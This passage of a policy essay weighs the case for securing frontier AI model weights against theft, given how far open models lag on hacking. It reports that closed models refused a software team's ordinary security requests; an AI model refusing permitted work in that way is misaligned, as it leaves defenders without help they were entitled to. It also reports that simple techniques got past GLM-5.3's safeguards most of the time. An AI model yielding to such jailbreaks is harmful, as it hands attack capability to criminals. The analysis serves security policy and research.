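Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Only the ones about theft and catching up are relevant to whether protection prevents harm.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release or theft makes possible beyond the harm people can already do. If criminals can already download a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails, another model that writes them equally well adds almost no risk.

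The harm a theft adds is best measured against what criminals can already do with open models, even though they can also pay for access to closed ones. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor for attackers and block them. Nobody monitors a stolen copy, so stealing a model that anyone can use for a monthly fee can still add a lot of harm.

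Stealing a model usually adds less harm than publishing it, because only one group gets the model and that group needs the hardware to run it. But publication also lets everyone know what attackers have and gives defenders the same model, which a secret theft does not.

Assessing only marginal risk also misses gradual growth in total risk. Suppose each new open model adds 10% to the harm criminals can do. Every publisher can truthfully say that its own release changes little, yet after seven releases the potential harm has nearly doubled. This is a good reason to assess absolute risk too, as OpenAI's researchers advised after their worst-case test of gpt-oss.

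### The strongest form of each claim

If an open model is as good as a protected one at everything dangerous, it is hard to dispute that a thief gains nothing by stealing the protected weights. Downloading the open model is free, legal and much easier than breaking into a company. The Code's comparison exemption largely reflects this reasoning, since it lifts the security duty for a model inferior to one anyone can download. For signatories, the remaining dispute is about models ahead of the best open one.

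The claim about catching up applies to those models. Its strongest form is that a stolen frontier model would do harm, but much the same harm will arrive a few months later anyway. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, applied this reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he wrote that an accidental open release would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk", though he still expected a clear increase in security incidents. If the argument holds for an open release, it should hold even more strongly for a theft by a single group.

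The claim about costs rests on comparing the cost of security with the cost of training. At the chip prices used earlier, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $22.5 million. If protecting the weights costs $3 million, an invented figure, it adds about 13% to that cost, but only 0.3% for a company that spends $1 billion on training. A developer that gives its model away also has less income to cover the cost.

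This is a good argument for proportionate measures, shared secure facilities or public funding, but it does not show that a theft would be harmless. The rules already spare many small developers, since those below the compute threshold normally have no security duty. A signatory whose model is less capable than the best open one may also be able to use the exemption.

Microsoft's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is the best-known statement of the claim about defenders and power. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and Mistral. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X to oppose a potential ban. Google and OpenAI joined later, but Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

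The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many outside teams can find and fix flaws in an open model. They also warn that a few closed providers would become single points of failure. They concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to dissuade the US government from banning or limiting open models. The letter concerns the freedom to publish, and its signatories do not ask for weaker protection of weights that a company keeps private. One danger of closed models they list is that such models "can be breached", which is a reason to guard them well.

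The benefits the letter describes also depend on everyone having the weights. If a criminal gang steals a copy and keeps it to itself, a hospital's security team cannot download it and outside researchers cannot examine it. Someone can therefore agree with the whole letter and still want a developer to protect its weights until it releases them.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, while laboratories that sell closed models lose customers to open ones. According to Lawfare, a source close to the Trump administration claims that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. These interests are a reason to check the evidence from both sides, but they do not show that either is wrong.

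### How far open models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. The scores come from an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score.

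By 3 December Kimi was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release has not followed a steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

Other researchers find longer lags, especially for hacking. *Open-weight models* collects measurements from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They include one for hacking alone, by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, so outsiders cannot see the questions.

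| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
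| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, separate tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The critics are right that the lead is short, since most of these figures are below seven months and none reaches twelve. But when models improve this quickly, a few months can mean a large difference in capability. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind on hacking, while CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

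The lag also understates how long a model needs protection when it is measured from public release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a thief can steal weights before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. If a developer uses a finished model in-house for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and an open model matches it three months after launch, its weights are worth stealing for nine months.

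Each stronger closed model also renews the lead. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. A laboratory that releases a better model every three months always has a model with no open equivalent for thieves to download, even if open models match each one within three months.

### What benchmark averages can hide

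A dangerous skill can improve much faster than a model's general ability. KrASIA reported that Z.ai raised its score on the hacking test ExploitBench from 24.4% with GLM-5.2 to 54.4% with GLM-5.3, although the base model had not changed. On Agents' Last Exam, a broader test of AI agents, the score rose only from 23.8 to 28.5. An index that averaged ten tests would rise by just three points if the hacking score rose by 30 and the other scores stayed the same.

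Average scores can make a closed model's lead look longer or shorter than it is. A closed model may be three months ahead on average but a year ahead in hacking. An open model that trails on average could also catch up in hacking after a few weeks of further training, with little sign of this in its general scores.

Tests also stop being informative when models score near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had this problem, and the two models looked similar until researchers published harder tests. The difference between public and private benchmarks in the table points to another weakness. One likely explanation is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see.

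AISI's tests may have made open models look weaker than they are, because its researchers made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Open models were also much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money. Measuring lag by average performance per attempt doesn't account for those extra attempts.

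AISI also cautions that its tests covered only hacking. The lag could be quite different for biological weapons or manipulation, and on the most convincing reading, the comparison exemption depends on those risks too.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. A main reason for the restriction was that the model could turn flaws into working exploits and combine them into complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AISI also found a significant improvement on long simulated attacks.

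Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Most of those benchmarks measured how well a model exploits known flaws.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

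The restriction could work only while the weights stayed secret. If someone had stolen them in April, they could have started looking for flaws on the same day as the defenders, without Anthropic monitoring their use.

GLM-5.3 may have been the first open model with comparable skills. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the delay for a safety evaluation with vetted partners, then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

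Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's have now reached the public. By that account, Mythos Preview's head start lasted about five months. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models.

It may have lasted longer. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. If Barry is counting back from the model's release in August, GLM-5.3 matches the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and checking flaws than at the deeper exploitation that had worried Anthropic most.

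### What protection is worth with a short and a long lead

Suppose a closed model can find 1,200 serious flaws that earlier models miss. Defenders have access to it and fix 100 of them a month. Criminals steal the weights unnoticed on the first day and can use any flaw that defenders haven't yet fixed. In one case, an equally good open model appears after three months, and in the other, after twelve. All numbers in this example are invented.

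The theft adds harm only until the open model appears, because the criminals could download that model anyway. If one flaw that they can use for one month counts as one flaw-month, a lead of T months gives them:

1,200 × T − 50 × T²

The subtraction accounts for the defenders' work, which reduces the number of usable flaws by 100 a month. Over T months, the number is therefore on average 50 × T lower than at the start.

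Suppose also that each flaw-month costs victims €10,000 and good security reduces the chance of a theft from 20% to 5%. On average, security then prevents 15% of the extra damage a theft would cause.

| | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed when the open model appears | 300 | 1,200 |
| Flaws left for anyone who downloads it | 900 | 0 |
| Flaw-months the thieves gain | 3,150 | 7,200 |
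| Average damage that security prevents | €4.7 million | €10.8 million |
| The same, if nobody can fix anything | €5.4 million | €21.6 million |

The twelve-month lead is four times as long, but protecting it is worth only 2.3 times as much, because the thieves have few flaws left to exploit by the end of the year. The last row is closer to a danger that software updates cannot remove, such as help with biological weapons. In that case, the value of protection grows in proportion to the lead.

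If the security costs €3 million, it is worthwhile in every case in the table. But if each flaw-month costs victims only €5,000, protecting the three-month lead prevents €2.4 million of damage, which is less than the security costs. The claim about catching up is therefore most persuasive when the lead is short and the model's extra abilities do moderate harm.

The developer pays the €3 million, but the damage falls mainly on other people. A company that counts only its own losses may spend too little on protection even when it is worthwhile for society, which is a good reason to make security a legal duty.

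### Whether defenders can use the time

The main reply to the claim that open models will catch up is that defenders need a few months in which attackers do not have the same model. AISI treats this lag as time to prepare, and Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's partners used their preparation time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

After someone finds a flaw, the developer has to write a fix and users have to receive it. An attacker can study a published fix to work out what the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could do this for Firefox before users had the update, at a cost of about $1,000. Software companies that used to have weeks to deliver a fix may now have days, and changing how they release updates also takes time.

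Critics answer that most defenders cannot use the time because they cannot use the model. Saxe complains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that public debate concentrates on denying frontier models to attackers, who already have strong open ones. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how two leading closed models refused a software team's ordinary security requests. Hugging Face met the same kind of refusals during the July break-in and turned to GLM-5.2.

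This is a strong objection to how companies share their best models, but not a reason to guard the weights less. A company can give thousands of defenders access through its own servers while keeping the weights secret. Saxe recommends roughly this approach, in which companies make closed models with strong hacking skills widely available, monitor their use and respond rapidly to abuse. A provider cannot monitor or cut off someone who has stolen the weights, so the proposal depends on good security.

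The two sides also disagree about who adapts faster. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities who is also quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Saxe points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips and can check software before they release it. This description fits large technology companies better than hospitals, so the value of a few months probably varies widely between defenders.

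### Stolen models without safeguards

Another reply is that a thief gets a more dangerous product than any customer does, because the thief can run the model without the provider's filters and account controls. The stolen files may also include an internal version that never refuses a request.

Critics can answer that open models have much the same weakness. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open models, and it overcame occasional refusals by asking again. Criminals can already get a model that complies with their requests, so a stolen model is more dangerous only if it is more capable.

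That answer works for a model that trails the open ones, but not for one that is ahead of them, because safeguards are then part of what keeps its extra abilities from criminals. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. They were testing their own company's product, but the result is consistent with a provider's ability to add filters and monitoring to a hosted model. Someone who steals the weights gets the model's abilities without those protections.

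### One publisher can lift the duty for others

Every stronger open release raises the capability level below which the Code does not require signatories to protect their weights, even if the publisher has not signed the Code or tested its model well. One careless release of a systemic-risk model with excellent hacking and biology skills can therefore let every signatory whose model is inferior in the relevant ways claim the comparison exemption from the security commitment.

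Critics would reply that the exemption only reflects the fact that a stronger model is already public. The harm comes from that publication, they would say, and making other companies guard weaker models would not undo it. The money those companies spent on security would achieve nothing, and a small company might do better to spend it on testing.

The critics are right only about theft. The exemption lifts the whole commitment, including protection against tampering. It also gives companies a reason to welcome a rival's early release, which could reduce their own costs. A narrower exemption that covered only measures against theft would address the critics' valid point and avoid most of these problems.

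The effect is also smaller than it first appears, because a company at the frontier gains nothing from the exemption for its best model, which is the one thieves want most. In December 2026 the best closed model on Raschka's chart scored 368 and the best open one 337. The exemption benefits companies whose models already trail the open ones.

Some open publishers also take precautions, such as Z.ai's short delay of two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also reports a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about open models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. The warning came a few weeks after OpenAI signed the July letter in support of open weights. The two positions are compatible if a company supports open release in general but opposes it for particular capabilities.

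### What evidence would settle the dispute

The sharpest disagreement is over how much harm attackers will do with strong open models. Lambert argued in early autumn that opponents of open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that GLM-5.3, now public, would cause harm on an unprecedented scale. More than a month after its release, there was little public sign of harm on that scale.

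A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly period of adjustment.

A rise in disclosed flaws is poor evidence for either side, because defenders who search harder also find more. Knowing which models criminals used in successful attacks would be more useful, but investigators can rarely tell unless they seize a server. If attacks on hospitals and utilities stay near their earlier trend through 2027 while models as good as Mythos Preview are freely available, the claim that a few months' lead matters little for hacking will be much stronger. If attacks rise sharply and investigators keep finding that open models were used in them, a longer lead would have mattered a lot.

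The sides also differ on how long the lead is in the skills that matter. An institute with private tests could measure this by running them on every leading open model within days of its release, as AISI has begun to do for hacking. Biology needs the same testing. The tests should also cover versions that specialists have fine-tuned for the dangerous skill, because a determined attacker would use those.

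Researchers could test whether defenders use the lead by listing the flaws that a closed model finds first and checking how many users have the fixes when an equally capable open model appears. If nearly all have them after three months, a short lead is valuable. If few have them after a year, companies are wasting the time that weight security gives them, and Saxe's case for wider access to closed models becomes much stronger.

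We know least about theft itself. The value of protection in the example depends on the assumption that security cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, and nobody outside the companies knows the real figures. It would help if developers reported attempted as well as successful thefts to the AI Office, but the Code's reporting deadlines cover only serious incidents, so a developer need not report a theft it prevents.
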